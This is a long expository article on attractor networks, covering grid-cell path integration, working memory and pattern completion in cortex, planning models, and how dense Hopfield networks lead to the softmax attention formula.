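Random spikes push the bump along the flat direction, where nothing pushes it back. In Burak and Fiete's simulations, the square of this drift grows steadily with time and is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons with very irregular spikes, it grows by about 0.25 squared neuron-spacings per second. After 400 seconds the lattice has slipped by ten neurons, about half the distance between blobs, and the grid map is lost; doubling the number of neurons would double that time.

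That is enough for the behaviour measured so far, since rats tested without outside cues have returned straight home after wandering 1 to 3 metres. Grid cells also fire more regularly than the simulated neurons did in the worst case, and landmarks can correct the estimate. Without landmarks, Burak and Fiete expect significant blurring within a few minutes to a few tens of minutes.

The edges of the sheet are a bigger difficulty. If opposite edges are not connected, blobs have to form and disappear at the border, which makes the floor of the energy valley uneven. Burak and Fiete had to reduce the input gradually towards the edges to keep the lattice regular. In one network where the input fell slightly too sharply, the lattice did not move when the rat ran slower than about 10 cm per second, and at other times it rotated. With irregular spikes, rotation ruined the grid in about 85 seconds.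 Connecting opposite edges removes these problems, but it is not clear how a developing brain would do this.

Errors in the weights can pin the bump in the same way, and nobody knows how much the weights vary in the brain. *Continuous Attractor Network Model for Conjunctive Position-by-Velocity Tuning of Grid Cells* (Si, Romani and Tsodyks, 2014) addresses this problem with a network whose cells respond to combinations of position and velocity. The network continued to integrate movement after random changes to its recurrent connections.

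Critics have also pointed to grids that stretch near walls or in resized boxes, because a stretched lattice is not a stable state of the sheet. Burak and Fiete answer that the lattice on the sheet need not stretch. If the velocity signal for east-west movement weakens by 20%, the same lattice flows 20% more slowly in that direction, and each cell's firing places on the floor move 25% farther apart along it. The fixed offsets in resized boxes and the intact torus on the wagon-wheel track both fit this explanation. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* (2024) still objects that a two-dimensional attractor driven by path integration is complicated to build and too rigid, and proposes a looser one that shares control with the cells' outside inputs.

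### A torus without a toroidal network

In the oldest rival theory, oscillatory interference, each cell computes its own grid by combining rhythms whose frequencies depend on the animal's velocity. Theta rhythms in this area typically lose their timing within about a second, or one metre of running, so the cells would soon lose track of position. Cristina Domnisoru, Amina Kinkhabwala and David Tank at Princeton measured the voltage inside grid cells and found that most had a rhythm, but it did not appear to help calculate position (Zandonella, 2013). Yoon and colleagues point out that slow voltage changes like those found inside grid cells fit an attractor network, but could equally come from a feedforward input.

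Feedforward models, in which grid cells receive their pattern from other cells in one pass, are harder to dismiss. Silencing the hippocampus can abolish grid firing, which suggests that place cells supply the pattern. But an attractor network whose internal connections are mostly inhibitory needs outside excitation to form any pattern, so removing that drive would abolish the grid even if the hippocampus carried no information about its shape. Gardner and colleagues argue that feedforward models fail to predict that grid-cell activity keeps its toroidal structure during sleep and in new surroundings while place-cell correlations change. They do not rule out feedforward inputs that work alongside the attractor.

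Activity on a torus does not by itself show which mechanism produced it. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) shifted the times of recorded spikes by random amounts. Shifts of about 100 milliseconds made little difference, but shifts of 100 to 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus while leaving the cells' grid maps largely intact. They also simulated unconnected grid cells that fire independently, and found that adding rhythms to the firing rates made the torus resemble the one in real data. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* shows that in networks with recurrent connections, a one-dimensional attractor combined with suitable inputs can also produce activity on a torus.

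A torus in the data shows that grid cells are tightly coordinated, but the coordination could come from connections among the grid cells, from a different kind of attractor, or from an attractor in another area whose activity they copy. Grid cells keep their offsets from one another in sleep and in new rooms, which rules out many simple inputs as the source but not an attractor in another area.

### Perturbations that would decide

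Burak and Fiete proposed several experiments to be run without outside cues to position. In the first, a brief pulse of light disturbs a random subset of grid cells. An attractor network should restore the cells' original activity and their offsets from other cells, whereas cells that compute position independently should stay shifted. But a population that copies its activity from another area would also recover, because the light would not have disturbed that area.

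Pushing the activity along the torus is more informative. If experimenters stimulate only some of the head-direction cells that feed the grid network, an attractor should shift the firing of every grid cell in the module by the same amount, including those the stimulation did not reach, and the shift should last. Independent cells would shift only if the stimulation reached them. To rule out a source outside the grid network, experimenters would have to directly excite grid cells that lie close together on the torus and see whether the rest of the module followed and stayed at the new position after the light went off. If the grid cells only copied their input, they would return to the old position. Kim and colleagues used this reasoning in the fly, where creating a new bump of activity changed the heading that the network then maintained.

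A third test is to block spikes within the medial entorhinal cortex without affecting the areas that project to it, and record the voltage inside grid cells. If the voltage still rises and falls in a grid pattern as the animal moves, the pattern comes from single cells or their inputs from other areas. If the pattern disappears, local connections are necessary for it.

The fly's anatomy makes such experiments much easier, because neighbouring compass neurons signal neighbouring headings and one spot of light can create a bump. Grid cells with similar positions on the torus are often scattered among other cells, so experimenters would have to record hundreds of cells, work out where each belongs on the torus, and then aim light at each chosen cell.

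## Does the cortex hold memories in attractors?

Theorists use attractors to explain how grid cells in the entorhinal cortex track a changing position, and also how other parts of the cortex remember. One proposal is about working memory, the ability to keep a few items in mind for seconds. It says that a recurrent circuit holds an item by staying active after the stimulus has gone. The other is that the cortex stores long-term memories by strengthening local connections during learning, so that a few active cells can later bring back a whole pattern. A circuit could do either without the other, so each proposal needs its own evidence.

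### Firing that outlasts the cue

In 1971 Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander reported that neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, kept firing while a monkey waited to act on something it had seen. In the task that most later studies use, a light flashes in one of eight directions from the centre of a screen. The monkey keeps looking at the centre for a second or more, then moves its eyes to where the light was. Many prefrontal neurons fire during the delay, each most strongly for one direction.

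This persistent activity needs explaining, because an isolated neuron's response to an input fades within tens of milliseconds. From the late 1990s, Xiao-Jing Wang built models in which cells with the same preference excite one another and also drive inhibitory cells, which inhibit the whole network. In these models, excitation through AMPA receptors decays with a time constant of about 2 milliseconds, inhibition with one of about 10 milliseconds, and excitation through NMDA receptors with one of about 100 milliseconds.

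The memory lasts because slow NMDA excitation keeps the group firing after the cue has gone. If a cell fires 20 times a second, its spikes are 50 milliseconds apart. When each spike arrives, the NMDA excitation from the last one still has 61% of its strength, while the AMPA excitation has vanished, so the NMDA signals add up to a steady current. If excitation were faster than inhibition, a chance burst would spread through the group before inhibition could respond. Inhibition would then silence all the cells at once, erasing the memory. Inhibition also stops other groups from joining in.

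In 2000 Albert Compte, Wang and colleagues arranged such cells in a ring by preferred direction, producing a bump of activity like the one in the fly's compass. Random spikes make the bump wander. *Interareal coupling reduces encoding variability in multi-area models of spatial working memory* points out that people's errors in spatial memory tasks grow linearly with the delay, as expected if the bump wanders.

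### Errors that follow the bump

Klaus Wimmer and colleagues tested this idea in 2014 with recordings from monkeys. If the bump drifts clockwise during the delay, cells that prefer directions clockwise of the cue should fire more than usual, cells on the other side should fire less, and the monkey should look slightly too far clockwise. Late in the delay, prefrontal firing did predict the direction of the monkey's error. In pairs of cells on opposite sides of the cue, one also tended to fire more when the other fired less. If the bump had only grown and shrunk in place, the firing of both cells would have risen and fallen together.

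The result is a correlation between the bump's position and what the monkey remembers. Prefrontal cells that copied a drifting bump in another area would give the same data. The local wiring also may not match the model closely, since *Mixed recurrent connectivity in primate prefrontal cortex* describes it as a mixture rather than a pure bump network.

Some memories also drift in preferred directions, which a perfectly flat ring does not allow. Panichello, DePasquale and colleagues (2019), in *Error-correcting dynamics in visual working memory*, modelled the reports of people and monkeys and found that memories moved towards a few stable values. This pull biases reports but also counteracts random drift, because a value near a stable point tends to stay there. The pull grew stronger when people had more items to remember and adapted to the values that came up most often in the experiment.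 Behaviour alone cannot show which circuit produces the pull.

### Pushing the frontal cortex off course

In 2019, Hidehiko Inagaki, Karel Svoboda and colleagues directly disturbed activity in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal area that mice need for planning licks. A cue signalled whether to lick left or right, but the mouse had to wait before responding. During the wait, activity in this area moves gradually towards a level that depends on the coming choice. *Embodied sensorimotor control* explains that several mechanisms could produce such a ramp, including movement along a continuous attractor and a slide into a discrete one.

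After a push, activity on a continuous attractor should stay where the push leaves it, but with two discrete attractors it should settle into one or the other. Inagaki and colleagues briefly altered the activity with light during the delay. It usually returned to the endpoint it had been heading for, but occasionally it went to the other, and the mouse then licked the wrong way.

They also checked whether single cells might hold the memory, for example by responding more slowly or firing in longer bursts. Recordings from inside the cells showed neither change, according to Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019). The most likely cause is therefore connections between cells, though these may extend beyond one patch of cortex. *Light Up the Brain* describes an experiment in which silencing the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, stopped almost all firing in the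 same frontal area. Silencing the frontal area also greatly reduced firing in the thalamus. *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands* cites other mouse experiments in which a short-term memory survived a disturbance to one hemisphere's prefrontal cortex but not to both, so one side can apparently restore the other.

The endpoints therefore look like true attractors of a large loop, and steady input from outside the cortex helps create them. They correspond to a choice between two actions, so this experiment does not show that the cortex can hold an arbitrary picture or a new phone number in the same way.

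### Memory without firing

Delay activity is often weak or patchy, which led Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks to propose in 2008 that synapses could hold the memory while the cells are quiet. Each spike lets calcium into the end of the axon, and the leftover calcium makes the next spike release more transmitter. Call the fraction of available transmitter that a spike releases u. It rests at about 0.2, and each spike raises it by a fifth of the distance to 1:

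u → u + 0.2 (1 − u)

Four quick spikes raise u from 0.2 to 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.67. It then decays with a time constant of about 1.5 seconds, so after one second without spikes it is still 0.44. The spikes also use up some of the transmitter, but this refills with a time constant of about 0.2 seconds. A second after the cue, the synapses among the cells that responded to it are therefore about twice as strong as the rest. A weak input to the whole network can then make those cells fire together, and their spikes raise u again.

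Activity-silent memory still needs recurrent connections that make a group of cells fire together. But the trace fades, so it is not an attractor unless repeated bursts keep restoring it.

Several experiments fit the synaptic account. Nathan Rose and colleagues used a magnetic pulse to the brain to bring back the activity pattern of an item that people were holding in mind but not attending to, as *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* explains. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* found that a trace of the previous trial's stimulus in monkeys' prefrontal cortex disappeared when a new stimulus came on and later reappeared.

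*Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation* found that recurrent synapses in rat prefrontal cortex have the required property of strengthening during a run of spikes. Reducing Syt7, a protein involved in this process, made animals worse at learning that a signal predicts an event after a gap. But stronger recurrent synapses would also help a group of cells to keep firing, so this result supports both accounts. Mongillo and Tsodyks have since extended the theory to explain how synapses could record when each item appeared as well as what it was. Grover and Heintschel (2026) discuss this work in *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory*.

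### Hundreds of prefrontal cells at once

Averaging over many trials can make scattered bursts look like continuous firing. New probes with hundreds of recording sites let researchers look at single trials instead.

Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded 8,225 single- and multi-neuron signals over 25 sessions in three monkeys. They used a classifier to distinguish the remembered location from the opposite one based on the activity at each moment. During the delay, the classifier's output jumped between high-confidence "On" periods, which lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and lower-confidence "Off" periods, which lasted 146 milliseconds. To avoid circular reasoning, the team labeled these periods using half of the cells and examined the other half. The remembered location explained 8.2% of the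 variation in firing during On periods but only 0.7% during Off periods, when average firing also fell to its level before the cue.

The team then looked for pairs of cells in which one tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of the other, a sign that a synapse may join them. During Off periods, which pairs did this depended on the remembered location. When the monkey remembered a given cue, two cells that had both responded to that cue were 2.5 times more likely than chance to fire this way. The synaptic theory predicts both results, although a shared input can also make two cells fire almost together.

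Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, used similar probes in two monkeys and found that total activity did not stop. In one example with 253 units, pooled firing was above baseline in 57 of the delay's 60 time bins. This held only when the cue was at the location the cells at that site preferred. For another location, firing was above baseline in one bin, so choosing the wrong cue could make persistent firing seem absent. If the cells had fallen silent together, the gaps between spikes would also have been longer than in data that mixed different trials, but they were not.

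The information still fluctuated. When the classifier was unsure, cells' preference for the remembered location was about 78% weaker. Decoding was also worse from cells recorded together than from cells pooled across separate trials, which suggests that cells lose information at the same moments. But the same gap appeared while the cue was on the screen, so these shared losses are not specific to memory.

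Both groups therefore find that a small patch of prefrontal cortex briefly stops encoding the location, but they disagree about whether its extra firing also stops. If the memory consisted only of local firing, a patch that had fully returned to rest would retain no information about the location. Yet Panichello and colleagues found that the same pattern came back each time.

Strengthened synapses could supply the missing information, but so could other areas. Mozumder and colleagues also recorded from the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, and found that lapses there coincided only weakly with prefrontal lapses. During parietal lapses, prefrontal cells' preference for the remembered location fell by about 12%. One area could therefore keep the location while the other lost it, much as one hemisphere can restore the other in mice. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would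 need a way to erase the synaptic trace without changing the firing, or to change the firing without erasing the trace.

### Recalling a pattern in visual cortex

The best evidence for the second proposal, that local connections store long-term memories, comes from the primary visual cortex of mice, where cells that prefer different stimuli are mixed together. Researchers can use light to activate chosen cells one by one while imaging the cells around them.

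Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles*, repeatedly activated the same group of cells in awake mice. Afterwards, the cells tended to fire together without stimulation, even the next day. Before this training, stimulating one cell had little effect on the rest of the network. After it, stimulating certain members of the group, about 8% of them, reactivated a particular set of cells 64.5% of the time. The change took roughly 60 or more repetitions, which suggests that the connections had changed in a Hebbian way, but the researchers did not measure the synapses.

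In that experiment the pattern was artificial. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, then trained mice to lick when they saw one moving pattern of stripes and to hold back when they saw another. They identified the cells that best predicted the activity of the group responding to the "lick" pattern. Stimulating just two of these cells recalled the whole group and helped the mice respond correctly to faint stripes. With no stripes on the screen, stimulating two such cells could make a mouse lick if the whole group became active, so other parts of the brain evidently responded to the recalled pattern.

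*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (Shin, Ogando and colleagues, 2025) shows which cells have this effect. The team showed mice pictures that create the illusion of a bar between separate shapes. About 4.3% of the cells in the upper layers responded to the illusory bar but not to the same pieces in a different arrangement. The team stimulated about 18 of these cells with no picture on the screen, then analysed only cells more than 50 micrometres from any target. A decoder trained on responses to four real pictures matched this activity to the right picture about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 48% for responses to the pictures themselves. When the team stimulated cells that respond to the separate pieces, the decoder did no better than chance.

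However, stimulation reduced the activity of the other cells on average. The extra activity in cells that respond to the picture also lasted only while the light was on, and a longer suppression followed. *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* reports that when researchers stimulated a few cells that preferred the same pitch while playing that tone, other cells with the same preference responded less. This is closer to competition between cells than to pattern completion.

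Anatomical data show that the cortex has the wiring for completion. In 2011 Ho Ko and colleagues found that cells in mouse visual cortex with similar responses were more likely to connect. Two-way connections are also more common than expected by chance in visual and prefrontal cortex, as *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026) notes. This makes the wiring a little closer to Hopfield's symmetric connections.

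In 2025 Zhuokun Ding and colleagues extended the first finding with the MICrONS dataset, which combines the visual responses of neurons in about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with an electron-microscope map of their synapses. Cells that responded to similar visual features connected preferentially within layers, between layers and between visual areas. Similarity in where they responded in the visual field predicted no extra connections once the researchers accounted for how close the cells' branches came to one another. Cells that received input from the same neuron were also more alike than this preference between pairs predicts, so the wiring seems to favour whole groups.

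Hebbian learning would connect cells that respond alike, but such wiring could also arise because the cells share inputs during development, and it does not guarantee attractors. The visual cortex may work like the one-line model of the square and round boxes does when its recurrent connections are weak, strengthening a familiar pattern while the input lasts and then letting it fade. Shin and colleagues' results fit this reading better than they fit a self-sustaining memory.

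### Planning as settling into a path

Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, extend attractors from memory to planning. They start from recordings of mice or monkeys performing sequences of actions. Different groups of prefrontal neurons represented the different steps at the same time, and the whole pattern shifted forward by one step as the animal moved on. By contrast, according to *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, the dominant view of planning is that a network generates a plan one action at a time.

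In the theory, each neuron stands for being at a place i after δ actions. Neurons for neighbouring places at successive steps excite each other, and neurons for different places at the same step inhibit each other. The connections therefore contain a map of which places lead to which. Reward enters as an outside input to the neurons for the relevant place and time. The network, which Jensen and colleagues call a spacetime attractor, settles where

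r(δ, i) ∝ exp(β R(δ, i)) × Σ_j A_ij r(δ−1, j) × Σ_k A_ki r(δ+1, k)

Here r is a neuron's firing rate, R is the reward at that place and time, and β sets the weight of the reward. A_ij is 1 if the animal can move from j to i in one action, and 0 otherwise. The first sum represents whether the animal can reach this place from the previous step of the plan, and the second represents whether it can reach the next step from this place.

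Suppose an animal at A can move to B or C, B leads to D but C does not, and food will be at D after two actions. Among the neurons for the first action, the first sum favours B and C equally. The second favours B, because the food input has made D active at the following step. The network multiplies the two sums, so C drops out and the network settles on the path A, B, D. If the food will be at D only at a certain moment, the input goes only to the neurons for that moment. Two standard models of learning from reward cannot handle this case because they do not keep separate values for each moment.

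Jensen and colleagues then trained ordinary recurrent networks to choose good actions when the rewards varied with both place and time. The networks came to represent the future without being told to. The connections between neurons for successive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the map of the environment and 0.72 with other maps. A weak push left the plan unchanged, and a strong push at one point on another good path switched the network to that whole path. But the trained network returned to its original plan when the push ended, so it had one stable state for those inputs, whereas the hand-built version had at least two. Both networks depend on their inputs. If the reward signal stops, the hand-built network's plan spreads out and disappears.

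The theory makes predictions that researchers could test with the same light-based methods as in visual cortex:

- Stimulating neurons that represent a place three actions ahead should make the animal more likely to be there after three actions, rather than to go there at once.
- The strength of the influence between neurons for successive steps should follow the layout of the environment.
- When the layout changes, different neurons should represent the future, and inputs rather than new synapses should cause the switch.

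Nobody has yet tested these predictions. The reviewers at eLife called the evidence in the first version "solid" for most of the claims. In October 2026 they called the evidence in the final version "compelling", but they were judging the model, the trained networks and their fit to earlier findings. A null result in animals could be hard to interpret, because networks trained on simpler tasks did not reliably develop this mechanism, and an animal might not use it in a simple laboratory maze either.

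### Compared with the hippocampus

The cortical experiments show cause and effect better than those in CA3. In frontal cortex, researchers have disturbed neural activity during a memory and watched it return to its earlier pattern, which nobody has done with a stored pattern in CA3. In visual cortex, they have stimulated cells chosen for what they respond to, which activated the rest of the group and changed the animal's behavior. They have also mapped synapses between cells whose responses they know. For CA3, the evidence still comes mainly from damage to the circuit and from place cells whose activity changes when the room changes.

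The cortical evidence is weaker than the hippocampal evidence about where the attractor is and what it stores. CA3 has a compact recurrent network with a few main inputs, and Neunuebel and Knierim could record those inputs alongside its output. A patch of frontal cortex is connected in loops with the thalamus, the opposite hemisphere and other cortical areas, so when it returns to a stable state, that does not show that the patch's own connections caused the return. The patterns in the visual and frontal experiments also came from many repetitions of a few stimuli or actions, or from repeated stimulation with light. The hippocampal theory has to explain how a single experience leaves a memory that a fragment of it can bring back, and the cortical experiments have not tested this.

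## How did Hopfield networks lead to the attention formula?

Hopfield's 1982 network can store about 0.138 random patterns per unit. In 2020, attempts to raise that limit led Ramsauer and colleagues to a new energy function, whose update rule is identical to the softmax attention in transformers. Machine-translation researchers had already developed attention for their own purposes, and the transformer did not come from the work on Hopfield networks.

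### Making the best match dominate

Hopfield's energy depends only on the overlaps between the current state and the stored patterns. Here it is simpler to measure the overlap with pattern μ as S_μ, the sum of ξ_i^μ s_i over all N units, so that a perfect match gives N instead of 1. Apart from a constant factor, the 1982 energy is −Σ S_μ². Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a steeper function F:

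E = −Σ_μ F(S_μ)

They argued that the old energy falls too slowly as the state approaches a memory, so several memories contribute similar amounts and the network confuses them. The update rule makes the difference clear. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, write it as

s_i → sign( Σ_μ ξ_i^μ f(S_μ) )

Here f is the slope of F, and S_μ leaves out unit i. Each stored pattern pushes the unit towards its own value with strength f(S_μ). For example, a cue in a network of 100 units might have an overlap of 60 with the right memory and 10 with a typical wrong one. If F is a square, the right memory pushes 6 times as hard as the wrong one. If F is a fourth power, it pushes 216 times as hard, and if F is an exponential, about 5 × 10²¹ times as hard.

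Krotov and Hopfield also give an example with more memories than units. Three units x, y and z store the rule that z is +1 if x and y differ and −1 if they are the same. The four memories are (−1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1). When x and y are both +1, setting z = −1 gives overlaps with the memories of −1, −1, −1 and 3, while z = +1 gives −3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 12 either way, so the old energy is the same for both values of z. The cubes add up to 24 for z = −1 and −24 for z = +1, so a cubic energy gives the right answer. Squaring fails because it scores the exact opposite of the first memory, with an overlap of −3, as highly as a perfect match.

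### Polynomial energies

If F(S) = Sⁿ, the number of patterns the network can hold grows as N^(n−1). The derivation starts with the network exactly in one memory and asks what happens if one unit flips. Its overlap with that memory falls from N to N − 2, which raises the energy by

Nⁿ − (N − 2)ⁿ ≈ 2n N^(n−1)

This is the signal that holds the unit in place. The flip also changes the overlap z with every other memory by 2, up or down at random, so each of those terms changes by about 2n z^(n−1). For random patterns, z has a roughly normal distribution with variance N. The mean square of the change is then 4n² (2n−3)!! N^(n−1), where (2n−3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n−3. It equals 1 for n = 2, 3 for n = 3 and 15 for n = 4. With p stored patterns the noise variance is p times as large, so the ratio of the signal to the typical noise is

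√( N^(n−1) / (p (2n−3)!!) )

To keep this ratio fixed as the network grows, p can increase in proportion to N^(n−1). If each unit may have a 0.5% chance of error, a network of 100 units holds about 15 patterns with n = 2, 500 with n = 3 and 10,000 with n = 4. If the whole pattern has to be free of errors, the limit is lower:

p ≈ N^(n−1) / (2 (2n−3)!! ln N)

For n = 2, the 0.5% error criterion gives the familiar capacity of roughly 0.14N patterns. But Krotov and Hopfield call the 0.5% threshold arbitrary, and their calculation covers only the first update, as does the simple crosstalk estimate for the 1982 network.

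Elizabeth Gardner had already studied similar networks in 1987. Networks with steeper energies need more connections. Multiplying out a cubic energy gives a separate weight for every group of three units, so the number of weights grows as N³, as does the number of bits in N² patterns of N units each. In all three cases above, the network stores between a quarter and a third of a bit per distinct weight, so a network with a steeper energy stores more mainly by using more weights.

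The steepness of F also changes what a network learns. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 memories on handwritten digits. With n = 2 or 3, the learned memories did not look like digits, and many of them contributed to each answer. With a large n, a single memory dominated each answer and had to contain a whole digit. Intermediate values of n worked best.

### Exponential energies

Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, went further and used F(S) = e^S. They proved that such a network can store e^(αN) random patterns for any α below (ln 2)/2, or almost 2^(N/2) patterns, if every unit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The probability that any unit in any pattern is unstable goes to zero as N grows. A network of N units has 2^N states, so two random patterns start to coincide by chance after about 2^(N/2) draws,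 for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday.

A network that recalls memories must also correct errors, which lowers the limit. If a randomly chosen fraction ρ of the cue's units are wrong, α must be below half of I(1 − 2ρ), where

I(x) = ½ [ (1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) ]

The theorem is about very large networks, but putting N = 100 into it shows how fast the limit on stored patterns falls as the cue gets worse. With a perfect cue the network can hold about 10¹⁵ patterns, with 10% of units wrong about 10⁸, and with 25% wrong about 700. This explains why Ramsauer and colleagues describe the basins of this network as vanishing, while Demircigil and colleagues call them almost as large as in the standard Hopfield model. The basins vanish at the maximum load, but at lower loads the network can correct a fixed fraction of wrong units.

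### From the energy to softmax

Ramsauer and colleagues wanted a network whose states are real numbers, so that it could be trained inside a larger one. They took the logarithm of Demircigil's sum of exponentials and added a quadratic term. For a state x and stored patterns ξ^μ, and apart from constants,

E(x) = ½ xᵀx − (1/β) ln Σ_μ exp(β ξ^μ · x)

The parameter β sets how sharply the exponentials separate good matches from poor ones. When β = 1 and every entry of x is +1 or −1, this energy ranks states in the same order as Demircigil's, because the logarithm is an increasing function and xᵀx always equals N. For real-valued states, the quadratic term stops x from growing without limit.

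Finding the bottom of a valley means setting the slope of the energy to zero. The slope of ½ xᵀx is x. The slope of a logarithm is one over its argument, and the slope of each exponential is itself times βξ^μ. The β cancels the 1/β in front, which leaves

slope of E = x − Σ_μ w_μ ξ^μ, with w_μ = exp(β ξ^μ · x) / Σ_ν exp(β ξ^ν · x)

The weights w_μ are exactly a softmax of the scores β ξ^μ · x. If the stored patterns are the columns of a matrix X, the slope is zero when x equals X softmax(β Xᵀx). The update rule replaces x with that expression:

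x_new = X softmax(β Xᵀx)

This jump never raises the energy. The quadratic term is bowl-shaped, and the term with the logarithm curves downwards everywhere, so its tangent at the current state lies on or above it. Replacing that term with its tangent gives a new bowl that lies on or above the true energy and touches it at the current state. The lowest point of this bowl is x_new, so the energy there is no higher than before. All the elements of x can therefore change at once, whereas units in the 1982 network have to change one at a time. The proof guarantees that the energy settles at a point where the slope is zero, which could be a minimum or a saddle point.

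The formula matches attention term by term:

| Hopfield update | Attention |
|---|---|
| State x | Query |
| Stored patterns inside the softmax | Keys |
| Overlaps Xᵀx | Scores QKᵀ |
| Sharpness β | 1/√d_k |
| Stored patterns outside the softmax | Values |

Attention puts its vectors in rows and the Hopfield formula puts them in columns, but this does not affect the result. The two formulas match exactly only when the keys and values are the same vectors. If they differ, the weights are still those of a Hopfield update, but Dehghani points out that the output is not necessarily a fixed point of this energy. Using that output as the next query may not lower the energy either.

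### Three kinds of fixed point

For example, a network might store three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and receive the query (0.8, 0.2). The query is closest to the first pattern, and its dot products with the three patterns are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.8.

With β = 1, the softmax gives weights of about 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. The new state, (0.46, 0.31), is further from the first pattern than the query was. The next two updates give (0.26, 0.38) and (0.15, 0.41), and the state converges to about (0, 0.44). The energy falls from −1.02 to −1.12 after one update and approaches −1.17. With this β the network has only one fixed point, so every query ends at the same blend, which is fairly close to (0, 0.33), the average of the three patterns.

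With β = 10, the scores inside the softmax are 8, 2 and −8. One update gives the first two patterns weights of 0.998 and 0.002 and the third almost nothing, so the new state is about (0.998, 0.002). This is very close to the first pattern, (1, 0), but the network never reaches it exactly because softmax gives every pattern some weight. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) shows that other functions in place of softmax can retrieve a pattern exactly and still allow exponential capacity.

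These are two of the three kinds of fixed point that Ramsauer and colleagues describe, one that averages over all the patterns and one that holds a single pattern. The third is a metastable state, which averages over a few similar patterns. One appears if we keep β = 10 and replace (0, 1) with (0.96, 0.28), which is close to (1, 0). Even if the network starts exactly at the stored pattern (1, 0), it moves to (0.98, 0.11) and then settles at (0.98, 0.14), halfway between the two neighbours. A query near (−1, 0) still retrieves only that pattern. Hopfield's 1982 network also tended to merge memories that were too similar.

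For two patterns of equal length a distance D apart, with no others nearby, the formula gives separate fixed points only when βD²/4 is greater than 1. In the example D² is 0.08, so the network could tell the two neighbours apart only if β were above 50. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that any set of patterns has a single fixed point whenever β times the square of the largest distance between a pattern and the average pattern is less than 1.

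Doubling the length of every query and key multiplies each score by four, which has the same effect on the attention weights as multiplying β by four. A transformer fixes β at 1/√d_k but learns the matrices that produce its queries and keys, so training can move an attention head from one kind of fixed point to another.

### What exponential capacity requires

Ramsauer and colleagues proved that their network can also store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the dimension of the vectors. They count a pattern as stored if a small sphere around it contains exactly one fixed point, every state in the sphere moves to that point, and the spheres of different patterns do not overlap. The retrieval error shrinks exponentially with β times the pattern's separation, which is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern.

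If all patterns have the same length, the separation is half the squared distance to the nearest neighbour. If lengths differ, a longer pattern can have a larger dot product with the query even when the query exactly matches a shorter one. For example, the query (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself but 2 with (2, 0). The theorem assumes random patterns on the surface of a sphere, so they all have the same length and this problem doesn't arise.

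The theorem guarantees very few patterns at small sizes. For vectors of 20 numbers, with β = 1, patterns about 13 units long and a failure probability of 0.1%, it guarantees 7 patterns. For vectors of 75 numbers and patterns about 8.6 units long, it guarantees 11. Scaling the first setting up to 512 numbers raises the guarantee to more than 10⁶⁰ patterns.

Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, calculated the actual storage limits of very large networks. For patterns whose elements are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the network can retrieve a typical pattern as long as it holds fewer than e^(N/2) patterns and β is at least 1. They could guarantee retrieval of every pattern only up to about e^(0.17N) patterns. For patterns on a sphere, the exponent grows without limit as β increases, but the basins become very small.

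At much lower loads the basins are very large. If the number of patterns p grows only as a power of N, a random cue can retrieve a pattern up to an angle whose cosine is √(2 ln p / N). With 1,000 patterns of 1,000 numbers each, a cue can be about 83 degrees away from a pattern and still retrieve it.

The transformer's scaling, β = 1/√N, greatly lowers the limit. The right pattern then contributes about e^√N to the sum of exponentials, and each unrelated pattern contributes about 1, so the right pattern dominates only until the network holds around e^√N others. Lucibello and Mézard show that this estimate is the true threshold for large N, so capacity grows exponentially with √N instead of N. For the 64-number keys of the original transformer, the limit would be about 3,000 random patterns, compared with about 8 × 10¹³ at β = 1. Longer queries and keys would raise it.

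Real data are also not random points on a sphere. In *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory*, Zhao and Tang (2026) tested whether networks could recover stored images from noisy versions in one update at β = 1. The standard softmax network did not reach 90% success on any of the main datasets, which included handwritten digits and photographs, even with only 10 stored images. Their network, which passes the patterns through a nonlinear function before comparing them, succeeded with 500, and they proved that it keeps exponential capacity if the patterns are well enough separated. When they normalised the scores, the standard network handled 870 small photographs and theirs handled 5,000. Much of the standard network's failure therefore came from the scale of the scores, which the capacity theorems control by assumption.

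### Where the patterns are kept

The 1982 network adds every memory into the same N × N table of weights, whose size stays fixed. The log-sum-exp energy cannot be reduced to such a table, so the network has to store every pattern separately and compare the query with all of them. If a network of 100 binary units held the 10¹⁵ patterns that Demircigil's theorem suggests, the stored patterns would take up about 14 petabytes. Exponential capacity measures how many stored patterns a short query can tell apart, not how much space they need. Attention also keeps a separate key and value for every token it can look up.

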